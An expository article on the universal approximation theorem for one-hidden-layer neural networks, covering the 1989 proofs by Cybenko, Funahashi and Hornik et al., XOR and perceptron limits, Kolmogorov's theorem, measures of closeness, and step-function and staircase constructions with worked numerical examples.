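# The universal approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer, and the step-function idea behind it

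## Networks with one hidden layer, and the question open before 1989

According to the universal approximation theorem, an artificial neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. Three proofs appeared in 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, used functional analysis. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, started from an integral formula and used Fourier transforms. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions.

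The usual informal explanation is that a hidden unit can imitate a step, and that enough small steps add up to any curve. The theorem establishes only that some network of this kind fits the curve. It does not establish how large that network must be or whether a computer can find it from data.

### Hidden units and the network formula

A neural network computes a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and many practical tasks can be described as functions. In *How Neural Nets Work*, Lapedes and Farber wanted to predict a chaotic quantity, one that fluctuates irregularly although a fixed equation governs it. Their inputs were several past values, spaced six time steps apart, and the output was the value at a chosen later time. Cybenko also describes classification as a function, which sorts inputs into k classes by taking the value j exactly when the input belongs to class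 j. An input of n numbers is a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in n-dimensional space, and the task is a function f on that space. Usually nobody has a formula for f, only examples of its values.

A hidden unit turns the point x into a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number, the bias, and applies a fixed function σ of one variable, the activation function, to the total. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where w·x is shorthand for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A one-hidden-layer network passes the same x to N hidden units, multiplies the output of each by an output weight α_j, and adds the results:

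G(x) = Σ α_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), summed over j = 1, …, N.

N is the width of the network. All the hidden units share one activation function and differ only in their weights and biases. Each unit has n input weights, a bias and an output weight, so the network has N(n + 2) adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network with four inputs and 100 hidden units has 600 parameters.

Authors use different names for this network depending on which layers they count, though the formula is the same. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only the hidden layer and write "1-layer network". They note that many others also count the output and write "2-layer". Funahashi counts the inputs as well, which makes three layers.

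The classic activation function is the logistic sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its graph is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 on the far left to near 1 on the far right, with σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(4) ≈ 0.98. Values for negative t follow from σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Older models used the threshold function instead, which jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.

A network small enough to compute by hand has one input and two hidden units:

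G(x) = 3σ(2x) − 5σ(2x − 4).

| x | σ(2x) | σ(2x − 4) | G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.45 |

Each hidden unit's output only increases with x, but the network's output rises and then falls because the second unit switches on later and has a negative output weight.

### What training does

Training is the procedure that sets the parameters from examples. An example is an input together with the desired output, the target; Lapedes and Farber typically had 500 of them. Training begins with some setting of the parameters and measures the total error

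E = Σ (target − network output)², summed over the examples.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter p by −ε ∂E/∂p, where E is the error and ε is a small positive number. The derivative ∂E/∂p is the rate at which the error grows as p grows, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the error. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published as a learning rule for networks with hidden layers in 1986, computes all the derivatives by the chain rule, working back from the output.

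Suppose the small network above has only one training example, the input x = 1 with target 1. The output is 2.05, which is 1.05 too high. The derivative of the error with respect to the first output weight is 2 × 1.05 × 0.881 ≈ 1.84, and with respect to the second it is 2 × 1.05 × 0.119 ≈ 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the output weights move from 3 and −5 to about 2.82 and −5.02, and the output at x = 1 drops to 1.88. A full step would also adjust the weights and biases inside the hidden units.

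Training leaves the activation function fixed but depends on its slope. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so a tiny change in a weight or bias almost never changes the output, and the derivatives don't show how to adjust the weights and biases. Funahashi credits the differentiable sigmoid with making a learning rule for multilayer networks possible.

Gradient descent can also settle at parameters that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Lapedes and Farber assumed in their argument that training reaches the lowest possible error, or nearly so. This held in their examples, but they added that it "is never guaranteed". Representability means that parameters exist that bring the network close to the target function, while learnability means that a training procedure can reach such parameters from the data. The 1989 papers settled a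 question about representability.

### XOR and the limits of perceptrons

A single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, already fails on a very small task. The function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For a threshold unit to compute it, four conditions must hold:

- input (0, 0), output 0: b < 0
- input (1, 0), output 1: w₁ + b ≥ 0
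- input (0, 1), output 1: w₂ + b ≥ 0
- input (1, 1), output 0: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, and the last condition fails. Geometrically, a threshold unit divides the plane along a straight line, and no line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other.

One hidden layer removes the obstacle. Let H be the threshold function and take

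G(x) = H(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − H(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

The first hidden unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and the second only when both are. Their difference equals XOR on all four inputs. Logistic units do nearly as well with weights and biases ten times larger: σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5) − σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15) is about 0.007 where XOR is 0 and about 0.987 where it is 1. Over the whole plane, this function forms a ridge along the line through (0, 1) and (1, 0). Lapedes and Farber found the same shape when they plotted a small XOR network.

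Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is the best-known analysis of such limits. Their perceptron classifies pictures in two stages. It first applies a fixed set of simple yes-or-no tests, called partial predicates, to the picture. It then accepts the picture if the weighted sum of the answers exceeds a threshold. Only the weights and the threshold are adjustable. Minsky and Papert noted that any theory needs some restriction on the partial predicates, because otherwise one of them could compute the answer by itself.

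Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) if each of its predicates may examine only a patch of limited diameter. Their proof uses a disconnected figure with two far-apart ends, each of which can take two forms. Changing either end alone connects the figure, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No predicate covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add, as with XOR. Each change alone must lift the sum over the threshold, so both together lift it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the figure. Minsky and Papert extended the result to predicates that may examine points anywhere, but only a limited number of them. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join, a perceptron for connectedness needs predicates that depend on many hundreds of points.

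These proofs depend on the restrictions, so they do not carry over to what Minsky and Papert call a Gamba perceptron, in which every partial predicate is itself a threshold unit connected to the whole picture. That machine is a network with one hidden layer of threshold units and another threshold unit at the output. Hornik and colleagues therefore credit the book with leaving open whether multilayer networks could do better. Minsky and Papert granted that a perceptron could in principle compute every predicate, but objected that the set of partial predicates "would have to be astronomically large".

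Others had already answered the question of possibility for finitely many inputs. Cybenko recounts that Nils Nilsson showed in 1965 that a network with one internal layer can divide any M points into any two groups. Mukherjee and Talukdar report a 1988 result by Eric Baum that N/d hidden threshold units, rounded up, are enough to separate N points in d dimensions into two classes. For XOR, with four points in the plane, that gives the two units used above. The points must be in general position (in the plane, no three on a line), since four points along one line in alternating classes require three units. Neither result covers a function on a continuous region, where the network has to be right at infinitely many inputs.

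### Kolmogorov's theorem

A much older theorem seemed to cover that case. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built out of functions of two. Vladimir Arnold disproved this in 1957, and in the same year Andrey Kolmogorov went further. He proved that for every n ≥ 2 there are n(2n + 1) continuous functions φ_qp of one variable such that every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube has the form

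f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), summed over q = 1, …, 2n + 1,

for suitable continuous functions Φ_q of one variable. The inner functions φ_qp are the same for every f, while the outer functions Φ_q depend on f. With two inputs there are ten inner functions and five outer ones.

Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, interprets Kolmogorov's formula as a network with two hidden layers, with n(2n + 1) units in the first and 2n + 1 in the second. Robert Hecht-Nielsen had made the same connection in 1987, and advocates of neural networks cited Kolmogorov in support of their methods. The formula is exact and the number of units is known in advance, whereas the 1989 theorems guarantee only approximation and do not specify how many units are needed.

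The problem is that Kolmogorov's formula needs new outer functions Φ_q for each target f, whereas a neural network uses the same activation function σ for every target and changes only its weights, biases and width. Gradient descent on the weights and biases cannot produce an unknown function Φ_q. The inner functions are also awkward because they are generally not smooth. Funahashi objected to Hecht-Nielsen's reading because the units' functions are not a given sigmoid, and Hornik and colleagues concluded that Kolmogorov's result "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". Funahashi still based one of his proofs for two hidden layers on a refinement of the theorem.

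When σ is fixed, a network with one hidden layer cannot represent every continuous function exactly. The logistic sigmoid is analytic, meaning that its Taylor series reproduces it near every point, and a finite sum of logistic units is analytic too. The function |x − ½| has a corner at ½, so no finite network of logistic units equals it on the interval from 0 to 1, although a network may come very close. For this reason Cybenko and the others required only that a network approximate the function, and they set no limit on its width.

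### Partial answers by 1988

Networks with two hidden layers, where the second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, were already known to be able to approximate any reasonable function. Lapedes and Farber argued that the first layer can form ridges, that a unit in the second layer can turn crossing ridges into a single localized bump, and that enough bumps can approximate the function's surface. With two inputs, each bump takes four units in the first layer and one in the second. Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion in 1987, and Cybenko gave a constructive proof in a 1988 technical report.

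Early results for networks with one hidden layer covered special cases. In 1988, Bunpei Irie and Sei Miyake derived a formula that reproduces a function exactly, but it uses a continuum of hidden units instead of a finite number. Funahashi noted that the formula also requires an activation function whose absolute value has a finite total integral, which excludes a sigmoid because it stays near 1 for all large inputs.

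Gallant and White (1988), in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*, did obtain finite networks, using an activation function made for the purpose. Their "cosine squasher", written here as c(t), is 0 up to −π/2, (1 + sin t)/2 from −π/2 to π/2, and 1 from there on, so its rising part is half a wave. The difference c(t) − c(t − π) equals (1 + sin t)/2 from −π/2 to 3π/2, which is a complete wave. Adding more copies, each shifted by another π and with alternating signs, continues the wave as far as the inputs extend. A single hidden layer can thus produce sine and cosine waves of any frequency, and the output weights can combine them into a Fourier series. Such sums approximate every square-integrable function, including every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, with closeness measured by the average squared error. Gallant and White fixed the connections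 from the inputs to the hidden units in advance, so only the output weights remained to be chosen.

The argument needs the exact sine shape of c(t), which the logistic sigmoid that practitioners used does not have. Cybenko wrote that evidence was growing from examples and special cases, but that there was no general theory. Nobody had yet proved that finitely many hidden units in one layer, all with the same ordinary sigmoid, can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region.

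## What "can approximate any continuous function" means

Cybenko's Theorem 2 closed this gap. It concerns the n-dimensional unit cube Iₙ, the set of inputs whose n coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and holds for every continuous sigmoidal function σ. Sigmoidal means that σ(t) tends to 1 as t → +∞ and to 0 as t → −∞, though σ need not increase steadily in between.

For every continuous function f on Iₙ and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width N and parameters α_j, w_j and b_j such that the network G(x) = Σ α_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) satisfies

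|G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in Iₙ.

In Cybenko's terms, the networks are dense in the continuous functions on the cube. A family of functions is dense in a larger class if, for every function in the class, the family contains a member as close to it as desired. Fractions are dense in the real numbers in the same way. No fraction equals √2, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get as close to it as desired.

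### The width depends on the target and the tolerance

The activation function σ and the number of inputs are fixed first, then the target function f and the tolerance ε. The network's width and parameters are chosen last, so they may depend on all of these. That single network must then stay within ε of f at every input.

No fixed number of hidden units is enough to approximate every continuous function well. For example, a network with one input and N threshold units cannot closely match a zigzag that goes back and forth between 0 and 1 in N + 1 straight stretches. Each unit switches only once, so the network has the same output at both ends of at least one stretch. The zigzag is 0 at one of those ends and 1 at the other, so the network is wrong by at least ½ at one of them.

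*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) proves that, for two or more inputs, networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are never dense in the continuous functions, whatever the activation function. For continuous activation functions, this was already a classical result about sums of a fixed number of ridge functions, which are functions that vary in only one direction. In *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, Pinkus (1999) compares this to polynomials, which are dense in the continuous functions on an interval although the polynomials of any fixed degree are not. He adds that density does not imply an efficient way to approximate functions.

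Cybenko attached a proviso to the theorem: it limits neither the number of hidden units nor the size of the weights. Some targets need large weights more than they need many units. Let σ be the logistic sigmoid, and let the target be its slope σ′(x), a smooth bump of height ¼. The two-unit network

(1/h) σ(x + h) − (1/h) σ(x)

differs from σ′(x) by less than 0.05h everywhere. An error below 0.001 therefore takes h = 0.02 and output weights of ±50, and an error below 0.0001 takes h = 0.002 and output weights of ±500. If no output weight could exceed 1 in size, copies of the same two units would do the job, 100 units in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

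The theorem is false if both the number of hidden units and the size of the parameters are capped. Suppose a network with one input has ten logistic hidden units and no parameter larger than 10 in absolute value. The logistic sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the network's slope never exceeds 10 × 10 × 10 × ¼ = 250. If a continuous target climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501, the network can rise by at most 0.25 over that interval, so its error is at least 0.375 at one of the endpoints.

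### Why the region must be compact

A compact set is a closed and bounded region of inputs. Closed means that the region includes its own boundary points. The function 1/x is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1, but this region leaves out the boundary point 0, and 1/x grows without limit near it. A continuous sigmoidal function is bounded, so a finite sum of hidden units is bounded too, and the error of any such network grows without limit as x approaches 0. For the same reason, no such network can approximate x² on the whole line, which is closed but not bounded.

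Using the unit cube is only a convenience. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that rescaling and shifting extend the result to other compact sets. Suppose the input is a temperature x between −20 and 40 degrees. The rescaled input u = (x + 20)/60 lies between 0 and 1, and a hidden unit σ(6u − 3) in the rescaled network is the same as σ(0.1x − 1) in the original one, so rescaling changes only the weights and biases. If the compact set has an awkward shape, one first extends the target to a continuous function on a larger region, as Funahashi does at the start of his proof.

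The theorem also extends easily to functions with several outputs. Hornik and colleagues approximate each output separately with its own hidden units, then place all the units side by side in one layer.

### The theorems of Funahashi and of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White

Funahashi's Theorem 1 reaches the same conclusion as Cybenko's on any compact set. Its activation function must be continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant.

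Theorem 2.4 of Hornik and colleagues covers squashing functions, which are sigmoidal functions that never decrease and may have jumps. For every squashing function and every number of inputs, the networks can approximate any continuous function on any compact set with the largest error as small as desired. The theorem also applies to measurable target functions, including those with jumps, a class so wide that Hornik and colleagues call the functions outside it "pathological". For measurable functions, the theorem uses a weaker kind of closeness, approximation in measure, which allows the network to be badly wrong on a set of inputs of small probability. The probabilities come from a measure μ that describes how often each kind of input occurs, and the theorem holds for every choice of μ.

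| Theorem | Activation function | Targets | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko, Theorem 2 | any continuous sigmoidal function | continuous, on the unit cube | largest error |
| Funahashi, Theorem 1 | continuous, bounded, increasing, not constant | continuous, on any compact set | largest error |
| Hornik and colleagues, Theorem 2.4 | any squashing function | continuous, on any compact set | largest error |
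| Hornik and colleagues, Theorem 2.4 | any squashing function | measurable, with any probability measure on the inputs | in measure |

The logistic sigmoid satisfies the conditions of all three papers. The threshold function jumps, so it satisfies only those of Hornik and colleagues. The sum of the logistic sigmoid and the bump e^(−t²) equals 1.5 at t = 0 and later falls back towards 1. This function is continuous and sigmoidal but sometimes decreases, so among these theorems only Cybenko's applies. Cybenko's Theorem 4 covers sigmoidal functions with jumps, but measures closeness by the average error. He credits Lee Jones with a simple construction that covers all bounded sigmoidal functions.

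The three papers reached their journals within six months of one another in 1988. *Neural Networks* received Funahashi's on 6 May and accepted it on 14 September, then received the paper by Hornik and colleagues on 16 September. *Mathematics of Control, Signals, and Systems* received Cybenko's on 21 October. Hornik and colleagues had already circulated their results as a discussion paper. They wrote that Cybenko later obtained the result for continuous targets, independently and by a very different method. In a note added in proof, they regretted not having known of Funahashi's work, which their theorem extends by allowing activation functions with jumps. Pinkus regards Funahashi's proof as independent of Cybenko's. He also lists a fourth much-cited paper from 1989, in which Carroll and Dickinson proved an approximation result for continuous sigmoidal functions, measuring closeness by the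 average squared error.

### Three measures of closeness

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, ties the choice of measure to the application. If the network has to perform well on all inputs simultaneously, the largest error is the right measure. If the inputs arrive at random and only average performance matters, an average is enough. For a network G, a target f and a probability measure μ on the inputs, the three measures are:

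- Uniform distance: the largest value of |G(x) − f(x)| over the region.
- L^p distance: the p-th root of the average of |G(x) − f(x)|^p, where p is at least 1. With p = 1 this is the average error, and with p = 2 the root mean square error.
- Distance in measure: the smallest number ε such that the error exceeds ε only with probability ε or less. If G and f differ by 5 on 2% of the inputs and agree on the rest, the distance is 0.02.

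A small uniform distance implies a small L^p distance, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. A small L^p distance implies a small distance in measure, because large errors on many inputs would raise the average. The converses are false. If G is off by 1,000 on one input in a thousand and exact on the others, the distance in measure is 0.001, but the average error is 1 and the largest error is 1,000.

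Hornik's example of a target with a jump shows the difference between the measures more clearly. The target f is 0 on the open interval from −1 to 0 and 1 on the open interval from 0 to 1. It is continuous wherever it is defined, but its domain is not closed. Any continuous function g on the line has an error close to |g(0)| just to the left of 0 and close to |1 − g(0)| just to the right. These add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½. By the same reasoning, the worst-case error of any continuous function is at least half the height of any jump in its target. A network with a continuous activation function is itself continuous, so neither extra width nor better weights can bring its worst-case error below this bound.

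The averages behave differently. The single logistic unit σ(kx) has the following errors on this target if the inputs are spread evenly:

| k | Largest error | Average error | Root mean square error | Inputs with error above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.139 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.044 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 0.46% |

As the unit gets steeper, the values in every column shrink except the largest error. One unit can therefore approximate the jump as closely as desired on average and in measure, but not uniformly.

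A threshold unit can match this target exactly because it takes the same values. With two inputs, though, a network of threshold units can also fail, for example when the target is 1 inside a circular disc and 0 outside it. Each unit changes its value only along one straight line, and finitely many lines meet the circle in finitely many points. Near any other point of the circle, the network is constant while the target takes both values, so the error somewhere nearby is again at least ½. This is why Hornik and colleagues could not guarantee uniform closeness for measurable targets, even with activation functions that jump.

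Their Corollary 2.1 guarantees this on part of the region. For every measurable target and every ε > 0, there is a compact set K of probability greater than 1 − ε on which some network stays within ε of the target. If the target is continuous, K can be any compact set, but for other measurable targets K has to exclude the points where the approximation breaks down. In Hornik's example, K could consist of all inputs at least 0.001 away from 0 and from the ends of the region.

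### Decision regions

Classification targets jump wherever two classes meet, so they aren't continuous. Suppose each class is a measurable part of the unit cube, and let f be Cybenko's decision function, which equals j on class j. By his Theorem 3, for every ε > 0 there are a network G and a set A of inputs, with volume at least 1 − ε, such that G differs from f by less than ε on A. If ε is at most ½, rounding the output to the nearest whole number gives the correct class everywhere on A. The proof uses Lusin's theorem to get a continuous function that equals f outside a set of volume at most ε, then Theorem 2 to get a network close to that function.

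Theorem 3 limits how large the misclassified set is, but not where it lies. As an extreme example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let class 1 be the rational numbers and class 2 all other numbers. The rational numbers have total length zero, so a network that always outputs 2 satisfies the theorem however small the bound, yet it misclassifies infinitely many points in every interval. For ordinary classes, the errors could still lie deep inside a class, and if the inputs that occur in practice cluster there, a misclassified set of tiny volume can cause many mistakes. The theorem of Hornik and colleagues removes the clustering problem, because μ can be the actual distribution of inputs, but it does not determine where the errors lie either.

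Numbering the classes on a single output also causes a problem. Where class 1 borders class 3, a continuous network has to pass through the value 2, so it puts some inputs near the border in class 2 even though the inputs around them belong to class 1 or 3. Funahashi describes the usual arrangement in pattern recognition, which avoids the numbering by giving each class its own output, trained to be near 1 only for inputs in that class.

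Cybenko gives a stronger guarantee for a single closed region R. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of R, choose a margin ε, and replace the decision function by the continuous function

t(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x)/ε).

Let t be the continuous function that equals 1 on R, falls steadily to 0 at distance ε from R, and stays 0 beyond that. By Theorem 2, the output of some network differs from t by less than ½ everywhere. If we accept x as a member of R whenever the output is at least ½, we are correct at every point of R and at every point whose distance from R is ε or more. The only possible mistake is to accept a point outside R that is closer than ε. For example, if R is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and ε = 0.05, mistakes can occur only between 0.35 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.65. We can make ε as small as we like, though a smaller ε makes t steeper.

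A network can classify every point correctly if the two classes are disjoint compact sets. Such sets always have a gap between them, so the function that is 0 on one and 1 on the other is continuous on their union. The union is also compact, so the theorems for compact sets apply to this function. Hornik's two intervals have no gap between them. If they ended at −0.01 and 0.01 instead, with those endpoints included, the single unit σ(1,000x) would be wrong by less than 0.00005 at every point in them.

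### "Neural nets can compute any function"

The popular version of the theorem is the title of an online textbook chapter, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*. The chapter qualifies its title by explaining that the networks only approximate functions, and that the functions must be continuous.

"Neural nets" refers to a family of networks. A network with fixed weights computes only one function, so each target function and error tolerance may require a different network.

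"Can" means that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The textbook chapter gives the example of a network that translates Chinese text into English, which may exist without anyone having a good technique for constructing or even recognizing it.

"Compute" suggests exact values, and Cybenko thought that demanding these for a general continuous function was "asking for too much". Exactness is possible, however, when only finitely many inputs matter. Hornik and colleagues prove that if a squashing function actually reaches the values 0 and 1, as the threshold function H does, then n hidden units can reproduce any values at n different points. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 should give 5, 2 and 4. The network

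5H(0·x) − 3H(x − 1) + 2H(x − 2)

does this. Its first unit is always on, and each later unit switches on at the next point and adds the difference. With several inputs per point, one first chooses a direction in which no two points coincide and orders the points along it. The authors remark that the proof extends, with tedious changes, to every squashing function.

"Any function" should be "any continuous function on a compact set" if closeness means the largest error, or "any measurable function" if the network may be badly wrong on a small set of inputs. The target must also be a function, with one correct output for each input. The chapter notes that a Chinese sentence has many acceptable translations, so a translator computes one of many possible functions. If the output depends partly on chance, no exact rule from input to output exists, and Hornik and colleagues list this as one reason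 a network may fail in an application.

The chapter ends its list of caveats with a more careful statement, that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. This statement still omits the condition that the inputs lie in a compact set. On the whole real line, the output of a logistic network with one input approaches a constant as x grows. The function sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so no such network can approximate it everywhere to within a tolerance smaller than 1.

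## From steep sigmoids to steps, and from steps to a curve

For networks with one input, the informal explanation is nearly a complete proof. A steep sigmoid is close to a step, and small steps add up to a staircase that follows the target curve. A complete proof must also show how much a steep sigmoid differs from a step, and why the sum of sigmoids still approximates the curve despite that difference.

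### Sharpening a sigmoid

A hidden unit with one input x computes σ(wx + b). For positive w, this equals σ(w(x − s)), where s = −b/w is the step position. A logistic unit outputs ½ at x = s, and a larger w makes the output rise more steeply there. For example, with w = 1,000 and b = −200, the step is at 0.2.

The logistic function takes the value p at t = ln(p/(1 − p)). It reaches 0.99 at t = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and 0.01 at t = −4.6, so the unit's output is between 0.01 and 0.99 only while x is within (ln 99)/w of s. The width of this window is 2 ln 99 / w, or about 9.19/w. Outside it the unit approaches its limits very quickly. At a distance u to the right of s, the output falls short of 1 by

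1 − σ(wu) = 1/(1 + e^(wu)) < e^(−wu),

and by symmetry it exceeds 0 by the same amount at a distance u to the left. The total area between the sigmoid and the step is therefore twice the integral of 1/(1 + e^(wu)) over all u > 0. Substituting t = wu turns this into (2/w) times the integral of 1/(1 + eᵗ), which is ln 2, so the area is 2 ln 2 / w, or about 1.39/w.

Both numbers shrink in proportion to 1/w, but the largest error stays at ½, since no continuous function can approximate a jump from 0 to 1 with a smaller maximum error. Increasing w only moves the inputs with large errors closer to s. The input s + 0.001 gives 0.73 when w = 1,000 and 0.99995 when w = 10,000, but with the larger weight the input s + 0.0001 gives 0.73.

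The convergence is pointwise but not uniform. At each fixed input other than s, the error tends to 0 as w grows, but no single w makes the error small at every input. The convergence is also bounded, because the outputs always stay between 0 and 1. Cybenko uses the same bounded pointwise limit in his proof for networks with any number of inputs.

A plot of a steep sigmoid nevertheless looks like a step. In *Sigmoidal Functions*, Kyurkchiev and Markov (2014) use a measure that matches this impression, the Hausdorff distance between the two graphs. They draw the step with a vertical line at the jump and find the farthest that any point on one graph lies from the nearest point on the other, where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. The Hausdorff distance d solves 1 − σ(wd) = d and shrinks roughly like (ln w)/w as w grows.

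| w | Window from 0.01 to 0.99 | Area between sigmoid and step | Largest error | Distance between the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0014 | 0.5 | 0.0052 |
| 10,000 | 0.00092 | 0.00014 | 0.5 | 0.00072 |

### Which activation functions give steps

In his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen requires the activation function to have different finite limits at −∞ and +∞. Sharpening the function then produces a step from one limit to the other. If the limits are −1 and 1, as for the hyperbolic tangent, halving the output and adding ½ gives a step from 0 to 1. A unit with input weight 0 can supply the ½. If the activation function has jumps, we should also require it to be bounded. Continuous functions with finite limits are always bounded.

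A sigmoid's shape between its limits affects only how large w has to be. *On Sharpness of Error Bounds for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Neural Networks* (Goebbels, 2018) considers the threshold and logistic functions, the cut function and an arctangent function. The cut function is 0 up to −½, rises in a straight line to 1 at ½, and stays at 1. With weight w, it differs from a step only in a window of width 1/w. The arctangent function, ½ + arctan(t)/π, approaches its limits slowly, and the window in which it lies between 0.01 and 0.99 has width 64/w, about seven times that of the logistic function. At a distance of 0.05 from the step, with w = 1,000, the arctangent unit is off by 0.006 and the logistic unit by about 2 × 10⁻²².

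The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which many modern networks use, computes r(t) = max(0, t). It fails Nielsen's condition because it grows without limit on the right, and sharpening it only makes the slope steeper. But two ReLUs together do satisfy it. The difference

r(x/δ) − r(x/δ − 1)

is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = δ, and stays at 1. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* contains this construction as a lemma: the 2017 paper needs only five nonzero weights, each equal to 1/δ, 1 or −1, for a function that matches the step everywhere outside the interval from 0 to δ. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, uses the same ramp to show that a continuous function can come close to a classifier that jumps. Whatever the distribution of the inputs, the probability that one lands strictly between 0 and δ tends to 0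 as δ does.

Linear units, with σ(t) = t, cannot be combined to make a step, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line. Universality therefore needs some condition on σ. Nielsen leaves the ReLU and linear cases as exercises.

### The staircase theorem

Mukherjee and Talukdar present the staircase result as one of the easiest approximation theorems to prove, and call it "somewhat inefficient". Suppose the target function f on [0, 1] has Lipschitz constant C, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y| for all x and y. Then for every ε > 0, some network with ⌈C/ε⌉ threshold units approximates f to within ε at every input.

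Let m be C/ε rounded up, and place steps at t_j = j/m for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1. With H the threshold function, the network is

F(x) = f(0) H(x) + Σ [f(t_j) − f(t_{j−1})] H(x − t_j), summed over j = 1, …, m − 1.

Take any input x and let t_k be the last step at or to the left of x. The units up to number k are on and the rest are off, so the output is

f(0) + [f(t₁) − f(0)] + … + [f(t_k) − f(t_{k−1})] = f(t_k),

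because everything else cancels. The network therefore has the right value at each step position and keeps it until the next one. Since x is at most 1/m from t_k, the error |f(x) − f(t_k)| is at most C/m, which is at most ε.

For the target x² the slope never exceeds 2 on this interval, so C = 2, and a tolerance of 0.1 takes 20 units, at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. The jump at t_j is

(j² − (j − 1)²)/400 = (2j − 1)/400,

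which grows from 0.0025 at the first step after 0 to 0.0925 at the last. The unit at 0 has output weight f(0) = 0 and contributes nothing. At x = 0.73 the last step passed is the one at 0.70, so the network outputs 0.49, while the target is 0.5329. The largest error occurs at x = 1, where the network still outputs 0.95² = 0.9025 and is wrong by 0.0975.

Even spacing wastes units where the target is nearly flat. Sutherland, who proves the same theorem, remarks that one needs a new step only when the target has changed by more than ε, so its total variation (how much it moves up and down overall) can replace the Lipschitz constant. For x² the steps then go at √0.1, √0.2 and so on up to √0.9, which with the idle unit at 0 makes ten units instead of twenty. Setting each tread halfway between the lowest and highest target values on its interval halves the number again, to five treads at heights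 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Five is the minimum with constant treads, because each tread can approximate only target values within 0.1 of its height, a range of 0.2, and x² takes all values from 0 to 1.

### Why a sum of sigmoids succeeds where one sigmoid fails

Replacing a threshold unit in the staircase with a logistic unit introduces an error of up to half the height of its step. The unit at t_j has output weight f(t_j) − f(t_{j−1}), whose size is at most C/m, so its error in the output is at most C/(2m). With a continuous target, the network can divide the climb into arbitrarily many small steps, whereas a target that jumps from 0 to 1 requires it to make the whole jump at one place.

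To complete the argument, keep the same steps and give all the units the same large weight w. Produce the constant f(0) with a unit whose input weight and bias are 0; it always outputs ½, so its output weight is 2f(0). Take any input x, and let t_j be the nearest of the other steps. All the remaining steps are at least 1/(2m) away, so each of those units is within e^(−w/(2m)) of being fully on or fully off. The sizes of all the jumps add up to at most C, so together these units cause an error of at most C e^(−w/(2m)). The nearest unit may be anywhere in its rise, but this only places the output between f(t_{j−1}) and f(t_j). Both are values of the target at points no more than 2/m from x. The total error is therefore at most

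2C/m + C e^(−w/(2m)).

Using enough steps makes the first term small, and then a large enough w makes the second term small. We choose the number of steps first because w has to be large compared with it.

In the example, the network Σ (2j − 1)/400 · σ(1000x − 50j), summed over j = 1, …, 19, replaces the 20 threshold units.

| x | Target x² | Threshold staircase | Logistic staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
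| 0.730 | 0.5329 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 |
| 0.949 | 0.9006 | 0.8100 | 0.8349 |
| 0.950 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.8563 |
| 1.000 | 1.0000 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |

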